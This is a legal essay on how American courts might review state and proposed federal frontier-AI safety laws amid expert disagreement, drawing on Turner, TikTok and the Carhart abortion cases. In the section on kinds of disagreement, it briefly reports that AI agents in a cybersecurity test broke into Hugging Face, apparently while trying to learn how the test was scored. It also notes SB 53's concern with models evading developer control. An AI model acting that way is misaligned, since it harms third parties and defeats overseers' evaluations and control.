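# Conflicting expert forecasts of AI risk as a basis for legislation

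## The laws, the disagreement and the question for a judge

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws to prevent disasters that artificial intelligence (AI) has not yet caused. The laws require companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to plan for a catastrophe, publish the plan and report dangerous incidents. Mary Edly-Allen, the state senator who sponsored the Illinois law, said it puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures.

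AI experts disagree about whether any such catastrophe is coming. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that underlies modern AI. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could end humanity, while LeCun has ridiculed the idea. Surveys of AI researchers show a similar spread of opinion.

Suppose a developer refuses to publish its safety plan and sues. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak about a hazard that a respectable part of the field considers imaginary. The state answers that another respectable part considers the hazard serious, and that if it waits for agreement, the disaster could happen first. The judge cannot determine who is right about the future, but can decide who should lose when nobody knows. Under American constitutional law, that decision depends on what kind of law the state has passed.

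### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the model for later laws. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenues above $500 million.

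SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition gives no minimum probability, so how likely the harm must be depends on how "foreseeable and material" is interpreted.

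A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from theft. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law bars materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith, and it protects employees who report dangers. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation.

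SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds, which the state then enforces. The law does not forbid anyone to build or release a model, and it sets no maximum level of risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* borrows most of the California law and repeats its definitions almost word for word, but it shortens the ordinary reporting deadline to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer must also file a statement identifying its owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

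The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this as a first for a state AI law. Under the text that the Senate passed, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents and must write a report that the developer publishes with redactions. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reported that both chambers passed the bill almost unanimously. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028.

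### The federal proposals

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main federal bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the original in July 2026 to set uniform national rules and avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had cosponsored it, now leads, without him, a revised version that contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing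 system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, first published an outline, which they announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

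Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on September 23 that it would permanently outlaw superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry.

Sponsors of these bills openly rely on expert warnings. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that "AI experts and industry executives are delivering a clear message". Representative Don Beyer, launching the SAFE AI outline, spoke of a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". In response, a developer's lawyer would call expert witnesses who do not share these concerns.

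### Why the First Amendment comes in

Most safety regulation does not involve free speech. A state that orders a chemical plant to fit a relief valve is regulating conduct, and the plant's owner is unlikely to defeat the order by showing that engineers disagree about the valve. The state AI laws are different because they work mainly through disclosure. New York's act relies on transparency rather than prescribing technical safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that a government regulates a company's speech when it compels the company to publish information about its products. The developer xAI has already made that argument against a separate California law on training data.

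The strength of the argument depends on what the company must disclose. Sokhansanj and Arnold read recent cases as showing that disclosure laws are safer when they require facts than when they require judgments. They cite a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. A federal appeals court blocked it, partly because it made businesses "opine on" those risks. SB 53 requires both facts and judgments. A model's release date is a fact, while a summary of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon looks much more like an opinion, although the company uses its own methods and the state does not dictate the answer.

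A developer could also argue that the model itself is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the ban targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. The argument is weaker for model weights than for source code, since no person writes the weights and hardly anyone can read them. The text and images that a model produces are closer to what people ordinarily call speech, but the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, was not prepared at that early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

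The state laws mostly raise the question of whether a government can compel companies to disclose information. The claim that models are speech would matter more in a challenge to a licensing system like MONITOR's, under which a company could not release its model until an official approved it.

A duty to post a safety plan on a website may have to pass a hard test because it compels speech, while a ban on building superintelligence might have to pass only the easiest test if courts treat the building as conduct. That result is slightly perverse, because the ban is an enormous burden and the duty is about as light as a state can impose.

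### Levels of scrutiny and the risk of uncertainty

The easiest test for a law to pass is rational-basis review. The law stands if a legislature could reasonably have thought it served a legitimate purpose, so expert disagreement hardly matters under this test. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), the state had banned plastic throwaway milk containers, but not paperboard ones, on environmental grounds. A trial court heard the conflicting evidence and found that the ban would not achieve its aims. The Supreme Court upheld the ban anyway, because whether it would achieve them was at least debatable. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Court said that a legislative choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data".

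Once a law burdens speech, courts ask whether it is content-based. A content-based law regulates speech because of its subject or message. Gilbert, Arizona, for example, set different size and time limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs giving directions to an event. A content-neutral law does not depend on subject or message. One example is New York City's rule that performers at a Central Park bandshell use the city's sound system and technician.

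Content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it, and the government loses if its proof is uncertain. Gilbert's sign code failed this test in 2015. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The bandshell rule met this test in 1989.

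| Level of scrutiny | What happens when experts divide | Who bears the risk of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | The law stands if its premise is debatable | The challenger |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The government must produce substantial evidence, but contrary evidence does not by itself defeat the law | Both: the government if its evidence is thin, the challenger if reasonable people could go either way |
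| Strict scrutiny | Ambiguous proof of the harm is not enough | The government |

In the middle row, "substantial evidence" means enough evidence for a reasonable legislature to reach the conclusion, even if other evidence points the other way. The row reflects Turner deference, a rule from two cable-television cases of the 1990s. Under this rule, courts ask whether a legislature's prediction was reasonable and supported, not whether it was right.

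Compelled disclosure does not fit neatly into the table. A law that makes a speaker say something particular is content-based almost by definition, so strict scrutiny is the starting point. But for commercial speech, such as advertising, courts often apply the more lenient *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny. For some required disclosures they use the still more lenient *Zauderer* test, which covers statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Because of the word "uncontroversial", expert disagreement can hurt the government's case in a second way. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, some courts have treated scientific debate about a hazard as a controversy, which takes the disclosure out of *Zauderer* and exposes it to a stricter test before anyone has weighed the evidence of harm.

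Under either of the harder tests, a court will look at the legislative record, which consists of the findings, hearings, reports and testimony that the legislature had before it when it passed the law. SB 53's findings state that "there is concern that advanced artificial intelligence systems could have capabilities" posing catastrophic risks, and they cite a report that the governor released and testimony from legislative hearings. This wording is careful, because the concern exists even if experts disagree about the risk. But it establishes little, and a judge who wants evidence of the harm itself would have to go to the report and the testimony. The record also includes industry's position, since a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the trade group TechNet as opposed unless the bill is amended. New York's findings repeat the sentence about concern almost word for word.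 The text that the Illinois Senate passed opens with definitions rather than findings, so the state's lawyers would need to rely more on hearings and other materials.

The form of the lawsuit also matters, because a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole, is harder to win than an as-applied challenge, which attacks one application of it. A developer would bring a facial challenge if it asked a court to strike down SB 53's publication duties for everyone, and an as-applied challenge if it contested a single fine over one risk summary. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent back two cases on Florida and Texas social media laws because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. For SB 53, a court would have to consider the release dates, the risk assessments and the confidential reports separately.

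### Three kinds of expert disagreement

"Experts disagree" can describe quite different situations, and several of them can arise from a single event. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before. Jacobs was evidently referring to incidents like this when she said, in support of the SAFE AI Act, that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

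Some disagreements are about facts that can be observed now, such as whether the agents got in and how many took part, or whether a current model can give a novice useful help with a pathogen. Experts may dispute the answers, but relevant logs and experiments exist or could exist, and the dispute may shrink while a lawsuit is still going on. A government that defends a speech restriction without having looked at such evidence is in a weak position.

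Other disagreements are about causes, as when everyone accepts that the break-in happened but not why. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. If so, one expert might blame a badly designed test, and another might see a general tendency in capable models to get around obstacles. The two diagnoses call for different laws. Better data can in principle settle causal questions, but often slowly, and courts applying strict scrutiny have refused to accept a correlation as proof of a cause.

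Other disagreements are about the future, such as whether a more capable successor would do the same thing to a power grid and whether anyone would stop it in time. No experiment on today's models can settle these questions, because the successor does not exist yet. A court can examine the forecasters' reasoning and past accuracy, and ask whether a sensible legislature could have believed them, but it can't check whether the forecasts are right. The case for deferring to a predictive judgment, a legislature's conclusion about what will happen if it does or does not act, is strongest here. Such a judgment is also easiest to abuse here, because a legislature can cite a frightening enough forecast to support almost any restriction.

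The best-known forecasts concern human extinction, but the state laws also cover much smaller disasters, those that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Someone who thinks there is no chance that AI will end humanity could still expect an AI-run cyberattack on that scale within a few years. If a developer called that person as a witness against SB 53, cross-examination could bring this out and weaken the testimony.

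## Turner and the choice among conflicting predictions

Turner deference arose from a dispute over the future of local television. In the early 1990s about 60 percent of American households had cable, and most of the rest relied on an aerial. After three years of hearings, Congress concluded that cable companies had the power and the motive to drop local broadcast stations, which competed with them for advertising. It predicted that the dropped stations would decline and that people without cable would have less to watch. In October 1992 it passed the Cable Act over a presidential veto. The act's "must-carry" provisions required larger cable systems to reserve up to a third of their channels for local stations that asked to be carried.

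Cable operators and the companies that ran cable channels sued. They argued that an operator exercises editorial judgment when it chooses channels, and that the law forced operators to carry stations they did not want in place of channels they did. They also thought the prediction was wrong, because broadcasting was still growing.

Both sides could check their claims against recent history. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had its own must-carry rules until a federal appeals court struck them down in 1985, and the court struck down a more limited set in 1987. For most of the years before the Cable Act, the country therefore had no must-carry rules in force, as the cable companies wanted. Experts for the two sides studied the same years and came to opposite conclusions.

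### Turner I: too little evidence to decide

In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), or *Turner I*, five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that must-carry was content-neutral and therefore subject to intermediate scrutiny. They reasoned that it favoured broadcasters because of how they transmitted their programmes, not because of the programmes' content.

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for a plurality of only four justices on the question of evidence. He accepted that legislators often have to forecast events without complete empirical support, and that courts owe those forecasts substantial deference. But the government still had to show that the harms it feared were "real, not merely conjectural", and a court had to make sure that Congress had drawn "reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence".

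Kennedy then split the government's forecast into two claims. The first was that without must-carry, cable systems would refuse to carry significant numbers of stations. The government relied on a 1988 FCC study in which about 20 percent of cable systems reported having dropped or refused at least one station. The study did not show when this had happened or how many of the stations soon got their places back. The second claim, that the rejected stations would deteriorate or fail, had even weaker support. The parties had produced no evidence that any station had gone bankrupt, given up its licence, cut back its broadcasts or lost serious revenue because of a cable system's decision. The plurality also wanted to know how much cable programming the law would displace, and it voted to send the case back for more fact-finding.

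Justice John Paul Stevens thought this was a mistake and would have upheld the law at once. He wrote that economic measures rest on "inevitably provisional and uncertain forecasts" and that some of the plurality's questions had no reliable answers yet. In his view, asking them would make the trial court speculate and might tempt the companies to change their behaviour to influence the result. But no outcome would have had a majority without his vote, so he agreed to send the case back.

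### What 18 months of fact-finding produced

The trial court spent another 18 months on the case and assembled tens of thousands of pages of evidence, including expert statements and the cable industry's internal documents. It again ruled for the government, over a dissent. The companies appealed, and in 1997 the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (*Turner II*).

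By then the record was much fuller and more obviously divided. In the 1988 FCC survey, 280 of the 912 stations that responded said that cable systems had dropped them or denied them carriage. Stations with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so Kennedy considered the possibility that every affected station had answered. Even then, the 280 would have been 21 percent of all the stations broadcasting at the time. The cable companies replied that the stations people watched were not at risk of being dropped. According to their expert, the average cable system voluntarily carried stations that accounted for about 97 percent of viewing in homes without cable.

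The figures on station survival seemed to weaken the government's claim that the broadcast industry was in serious danger. Only 31 stations stopped broadcasting during the years without must-carry, one of them after a tornado destroyed its transmitter, while about 263 new ones started. Kennedy answered that this growth was coming to an end. It had slowed from 4.5 percent in 1986 to 1.7 percent by 1992, and after 1988 stations began to fail in increasing numbers. Broadcasters' advertising revenue fell by 11 percent in real terms between 1986 and 1991, while cable's nearly doubled.

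These trends had other possible explanations. At the argument in October 1996, the companies' lawyer, Bartow Farr, pointed out that new stations put pressure on existing ones whether or not anybody has cable, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996). Kennedy himself mentioned the recession of 1990 to 1992. He did not try to estimate how much of the decline each factor had caused, because it was "for Congress to determine the better explanation". Turner deference therefore covers some disputes about causes, although the phrase "predictive judgment" suggests that it covers only forecasts.

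### From conflicting views to a reasonable conclusion

The trial court had decided the case by summary judgment, without a trial. A judge normally cannot do that when the evidence conflicts on a fact that matters. In *Turner I*, the plurality voted to send the case back because factual questions remained unresolved. By *Turner II*, the experts contradicted each other on almost everything, but the Court still ruled for the government without requiring a trial.

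It could do so because Kennedy asked whether Congress could reasonably have concluded, from substantial evidence, that stations would fail without must-carry. Deciding whether they would actually fail would have required someone to hear the witnesses and choose between them. A witness who says the stations will be fine contradicts the prediction but does not show that it was unreasonable to make. Kennedy borrowed a principle from the review of administrative agencies, under which evidence can be substantial even if it would support "two inconsistent conclusions". He added that Congress deserves more deference than an agency does.

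The small number of failures did not invalidate the law either. "Congress is under no obligation to wait until the entire harm occurs", Kennedy wrote. It could assume that a five-year downward trend would continue and believe an FCC commissioner who had warned that the early cases were the tip of the iceberg. The word "entire" matters because some of the harm had already happened, and Congress was predicting more of it.

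The cable companies also had to make a prediction. They said must-carry would force operators to keep carrying stations that they had once chosen freely but might now want to replace. One justice asked Farr whether there was "anything but a speculative basis" for measuring that burden. Farr conceded there was no particular way to measure it, because must-carry had been in force since 1992 and nobody could observe what operators would do without it. Anyone who challenges a preventive law after it takes effect is likely to have the same difficulty.

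The burden the Court could measure was modest. Broadcasters had gained places on 5,880 channels out of roughly 500,000 nationwide, and 94.5 percent of cable systems had not had to drop anything. This made it easier to uphold the law on disputed evidence, although the Court did not say that a heavier burden would have required stronger proof of harm.

*Turner II* leaves unclear whether a government can defend a law entirely with evidence gathered during a lawsuit if the legislature had little evidence when it voted. Kennedy described the test as whether substantial evidence "in the record before Congress" supported its conclusion, but he also used evidence that the parties had gathered years after the vote, treating it as confirmation of what Congress had concluded. A government can therefore at least strengthen its case during a lawsuit.

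### Which passages had five votes

Only four justices backed all of *Turner II*, though lawyers often quote it as if a majority had. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, Stevens and Justice David Souter joined Kennedy's whole opinion. Justice Stephen Breyer supplied the fifth vote, but he did not join Part II-A-1 "insofar as" it relied on the theory that cable companies were behaving anticompetitively. That part contains two of the most quotable lines on divided evidence.

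| What the opinion says | Page | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Courts must defer to Congress's findings on the harm and the remedy | 196 | Majority |
| The Constitution gives Congress the job of weighing conflicting evidence | 199 | Four justices, and Breyer in part |
| The issue is whether Congress had substantial evidence, "given conflicting views" of the industry's future | 207–208 | Four justices, and Breyer in part |
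| Evidence can be substantial even if it supports inconsistent conclusions | 211 | Majority |
| Congress need not wait for the entire harm | 212 | Majority |

Breyer arguably accepted the lines on pages 199 and 207–208 too, since they state general principles and he objected to a particular economic theory. But Kennedy wrote both while defending that theory, so the point is open to dispute. A lawyer defending a law on a divided record would do better to cite page 211, which supports nearly the same proposition.

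Five justices accepted the forecast of what would happen without must-carry, but only four accepted the full account of why. Breyer, the fifth, agreed in his separate opinion that cable systems would probably carry significantly fewer local stations, that the stations' revenue would fall and that their programmes would get worse. He did not need to decide whether cable companies would drop stations to crush a competitor or simply because few people watched them. Viewers without cable would lose out either way, and he thought Congress could protect their access to a "rich mix" of programmes. He admitted that the law exacted a "serious First Amendment price" but thought it would help the typical viewer without cable more than it hurt the typical cable subscriber.

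### O'Connor's dissent

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, agreed that courts owe deference to Congress's predictions and that conflicting evidence does not automatically require a trial. But she thought that sharp conflicts in the evidence could cast doubt on whether a finding was reasonable, and that judges had to examine each step in the argument before deferring to the conclusion.

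In dissent, Justice O'Connor found steps missing from the majority's reasoning. The majority had counted dropped stations without asking how many others served the same area, or whether anybody without cable watched the dropped ones. Federal Trade Commission staff had reported in 1991 that most refusals to carry a station involved either remote stations that duplicated a network's programmes or local ones that few people watched. Nearly every local market had at least as many commercial stations in 1992 as in 1987. Some claims of hardship were also weak. The cable side had evidence that one ABC affiliate that complained of losing carriage had increased its net revenue by $3.8 million over the period. She also objected that Congress had dismissed a cheap alternative, a switch that lets viewers change between cable and an aerial, largely on the basis of technical evidence about six years old.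 She thought deference to Congress on fast-changing technology did not extend to "unquestionably outdated information".

Kennedy replied that this level of detail would be an "improper burden" on a legislature. His reply was reasonable, because few statutes would survive if Congress had to analyse every local market before acting. But O'Connor's objection was that the government had not connected its numbers to the harm it described. A large number of dropped stations is weak evidence that viewers will suffer if hardly anyone was watching those stations. The dissent seems stronger than the majority on this question, even if Congress deserved the benefit of the doubt overall.

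O'Connor also thought strict scrutiny should apply. The government had defended must-carry partly as a way to preserve "quality" local programmes, and she regarded that as a preference for particular content.

### Testimony from people with something to gain

Much of the testimony about cable companies' motives came from broadcasters' trade associations, several of which were parties to the lawsuit. O'Connor thought judges should treat that testimony "with a degree of skepticism".

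Kennedy answered on page 199 that legislatures naturally hear from the people whom a law will affect most. The cable industry had sent its own witnesses, including Ted Turner, the president of the company the case is named after. Kennedy also noted that much of the broadcasters' testimony cited independent sources or information that others could verify, so he was relying on more than the witnesses' word.

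The most persuasive evidence came from the cable industry's own files. One memo told cable systems to launch a channel in which their parent company had an interest, and to "make one free" if they had no free channels. A large cable company's study estimated that a popular station in a major market would lose $1.48 million in revenue if it lost 5 percent of its cable viewers. These documents are hard to dismiss as lobbying, because the cable industry had no reason to help broadcasters.

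*Turner II* does not bar a legislature from relying on interested witnesses, and a challenger cannot defeat a law merely by showing who paid them. But Kennedy defended that testimony in a part of the opinion that Breyer joined only in part, and the defence depended on corroboration. It would give much weaker support to a law based only on the uncorroborated opinions of people who stood to benefit.

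### Content-neutral laws

In both *Turner* decisions, the majority considered the law content-neutral, and Kennedy gave that as a reason for allowing Congress some latitude. Stevens was more explicit, writing in 1994 that findings behind economic measures with only incidental effects on speech deserve more deference than findings behind content-based restrictions. In 1997 he added that if must-carry had regulated the content of speech, the Court's task "would be quite different".

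The Supreme Court later confirmed the limit when it refused to extend *Turner* to California's restriction on violent video games. A content-based law can still rest on a prediction, but a reasonable prediction does not guarantee that a court will uphold the law.

### Congress and state legislatures

Kennedy gave two reasons for deferring to Congress. It is better equipped than a court to "amass and evaluate the vast amounts of data" that bear on a complicated policy. Judges must also respect its authority to legislate, which includes making predictions "when enacting nationwide regulatory policy".

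The first reason could apply to a state legislature that holds hearings, commissions reports and questions experts. It fits less well if a legislature passes a bill quickly with little research. The second reason is harder to apply to states. A state legislature also holds legislative power and makes predictions whenever it regulates a new industry, but it does not enact nationwide policy and is not a coequal branch of the federal government. The Court did not decide in *Turner* whether either reason extends to state legislatures, because only an act of Congress was before it.

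The Supreme Court deferred to a state legislature on disputed evidence in *Clover Leaf Creamery*, the milk-container case, but only under rational-basis review. A state defending a speech regulation can fairly argue that its legislature deserves similar deference under intermediate scrutiny, but that argument would extend *Turner* beyond its holding.

### Trends and events without precedent

In 1992, Congress could extrapolate from past events. Cable systems had dropped stations and some stations had failed, so Congress had to predict whether that pattern would continue. It is less clear what a court should do when the feared event has never happened.

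*Turner I* leaves the government some room to argue from how an industry works, because the plurality quoted a lower court's view that a speech regulation needs "either empirical support or at least sound reasoning". Stevens went further, writing that Congress could have inferred from cable companies' control of the wire and their financial interests that they would start dropping stations, even without any record of their having done so. No other justice joined that opinion. The plurality had asked for evidence of actual financial damage, which the government had by 1997.

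The Court came closer to addressing an unprecedented event in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law that would in effect ban TikTok, a video platform with more than 170 million American users, unless its Chinese-controlled parent, ByteDance, sold the American operation. One of Congress's main concerns was that China could force ByteDance to hand over users' personal data. TikTok said in its *TTI v. Garland Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction* (December 2024) that the government had repeatedly admitted having no evidence that China had ever misused the platform in the ways the government feared.

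TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected or what a foreign government could do with it. It argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because China had better ways to get such information. The Supreme Court applied Turner and deferred to the government's prediction. It said that even if China had not yet used ByteDance in this way, TikTok had given no basis for thinking the prediction was unreasonable. The Court quoted Kennedy's passage on forecasting without complete empirical support. That passage had only four votes in 1994, but in 2025 it appeared in an opinion for the Court, and no justice dissented from the result.

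The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* describes a case in which the cable company Cablevision asked the Supreme Court to consider overruling both *Turner* decisions. The Court did not overrule them, and it later relied on both in *TikTok*.

The decision shows that a government can restrict speech to prevent something that has not happened yet. But the prediction in *TikTok* had a good deal of support. The data existed, Chinese law gave the government power to obtain it, and China had spent years collecting information on Americans by other means. The remaining uncertainty was whether China would use TikTok to collect it too. Predicting that is much less speculative than predicting what a technology will be able to do before anyone has built it.

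The case also involved national security, where courts give the government's "informed judgment" substantial respect. The Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would require a separate inquiry. It relied only on the public record, not the classified evidence. It based its decision on the government's concern about data collection and did not endorse the more contentious fear that China would secretly manipulate what users saw. The appeals court had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law, but the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny.

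Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, doubted that the law was content-neutral. He acknowledged that judging what a foreign adversary may do involves "large elements of prophecy" and said he did not know whether the law would work. Still, he thought years of government study had supplied a compelling reason for concern.

*TikTok* was also an easier case than *Turner* in that the evidence conflicted less. The Court noted that no legislator appeared to have disputed the security risk from TikTok's data collection, and the bill passed the House 352 to 65 and the Senate 79 to 18. The company contested how likely the harm was, but the Court faced nothing like the rival studies and expert declarations that filled the record in *Turner II*.

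## Legislating under medical and scientific uncertainty, from Gonzales to Chiles

Legislatures have regulated medicine for more than a century while doctors disagreed about it, so medical cases show more directly than *Turner* how much weight courts give to a dispute among scientists. States like to quote Justice Kennedy's statement in the Supreme Court abortion case *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007) that legislatures have "wide discretion to pass legislation in areas where there is medical and scientific uncertainty". A state defending an AI law would want to quote it too, because it seems to make disagreement among experts help the state's case.

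Kennedy cited older cases. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination, although some doctors thought vaccination worthless or dangerous. In *Marshall v. United States* (1974), it let Congress keep drug addicts with two or more felony convictions out of a treatment programme, when nobody knew which addicts would benefit from treatment. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), it let Kansas confine a sex offender after his prison term, although psychiatrists disagreed about whether paedophilia was a mental illness. None of these cases was about speech. Since 2000 the justices have argued over whether legislatures have the same latitude when a law burdens a right that courts guard more closely.

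### Stenberg: disagreement as a sign of risk

*Stenberg v. Carhart* (2000) concerned a Nebraska ban on what the state called "partial birth abortion", a method in which a doctor removes the fetus largely whole. Doctors call it intact dilation and evacuation, or dilation and extraction (D&X). The ban had an exception to save a woman's life but none to protect her health. LeRoy Carhart, a doctor who performed abortions in Nebraska, sued.

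At that time, the Court judged abortion laws by the "undue burden" test of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). A state could not put a substantial obstacle in front of a woman seeking an abortion before the fetus could survive outside the womb. It also had to allow abortions that were necessary, in appropriate medical judgment, to protect the woman's health.

Medical organisations disagreed about whether women ever needed the method. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) could identify no case where it was the only way to protect a woman's life or health, but said it might be the best way for a particular woman. The American Medical Association recommended against it unless the alternatives were materially riskier. Another physicians' group argued that the method created special dangers, and ACOG replied that the alternatives had similar or greater ones. The Supreme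 Court agreed with Nebraska that no general studies compared the safety of the procedures.

Justice Breyer, writing for five justices, held that this division counted against the state, so Nebraska could not win by producing doctors who disagreed with Carhart's. He wrote that uncertainty "signals the presence of risk, not its absence". A ban without a health exception would expose some women to needless harm if the doctors who thought the method safer were right, while the exception would merely be unnecessary if they were wrong.

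Breyer's argument is precautionary, since he would have the court act on the chance that the worried experts are right. Supporters of AI legislation reason similarly, but to justify a law rather than to strike one down, as Breyer did.

### Gonzales: disagreement as room to legislate

Congress passed a national ban in 2003, again without a health exception. The Department of Justice's *Gonzales v. Carhart* brief noted that this followed more hearings and that the margins were wide. Congress also tried to remove the disagreement that had decided *Stenberg*. According to the Supreme Court, Congress declared that it did not have to accept the Nebraska trial court's findings. Congress then found a "moral, medical, and ethical consensus" that the procedure was inhumane and never medically necessary.

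Doctors and abortion providers sued in Nebraska, California and New York. After hearing extensive medical evidence, all three trial judges ruled the act unconstitutional. The New York judge did so reluctantly, because he thought the government's experts had effectively answered the claims that the method was safer, and he found many of the supposed medical reasons for it theoretical or false. But a significant body of medical opinion still disagreed, and he thought that was enough under *Stenberg* to strike down the act.

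The Supreme Court upheld the act by five votes to four. Kennedy, who had dissented in *Stenberg*, wrote the opinion. Justice Samuel Alito had replaced Justice O'Connor, who had been in the *Stenberg* majority. Kennedy assumed that the undue-burden test still applied. He reasoned that doctors had other methods available and that nobody had settled whether the ban would ever create a significant health risk. He considered that uncertainty a sufficient reason to reject a facial challenge, because otherwise any part of the medical community could veto a regulation by refusing to go along with it. A woman with a particular condition could still bring an as-applied challenge.

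Kennedy, however, rejected the government's request to uphold the act on Congress's findings alone. Some of those findings were wrong. Congress had said that no medical school taught the procedure, but trial witnesses showed that leading schools did. It had also claimed a medical consensus that did not exist. Kennedy wrote that courts keep an "independent constitutional duty" to review the facts when constitutional rights are at stake, and that "uncritical deference" to these findings would be inappropriate.

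The false claim of consensus did the law little damage, because Kennedy set it aside and found that disagreement among experts was enough to uphold the law. This suggests that a legislature gains nothing by claiming that experts agree when they don't. SB 53's findings are cautiously worded and make no such claim.

Justice Ginsburg called the Gonzales decision "alarming" in a dissent for four justices. She thought the majority had treated the medical evidence as uncertain when it strongly favored one side. None of the six doctors who testified before Congress had performed the procedure, but very experienced doctors had testified under cross-examination at the trials that it was safer for women with conditions such as uterine scarring, bleeding disorders or heart disease. Even if the science had been uncertain, she added, the Court's precedents required a health exception.

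She also objected that Kennedy was inconsistent about evidence. He wrote that some women come to regret their abortions but conceded that he had no reliable data on how often this happens. It is hard to see why that claim needed less support than the doctors' claims about safety.

### Whole Woman's Health: the trial record prevails

In 2013 Texas required doctors who perform abortions to have admitting privileges at a hospital within 30 miles, and required clinics to meet the standards of surgical centres. The state said both rules would protect women's health. A federal appeals court upheld most of the law, reasoning that legislatures, not courts, resolve medical uncertainty.

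In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by five votes to three. Breyer wrote that the appeals court had misread the precedents, since *Gonzales* had required independent review. Texas had written no findings into its statute, so the trial judge had good reason to rely on the expert reports and testimony. Breyer also read the undue-burden test as requiring courts to weigh a law's benefits against its burdens.

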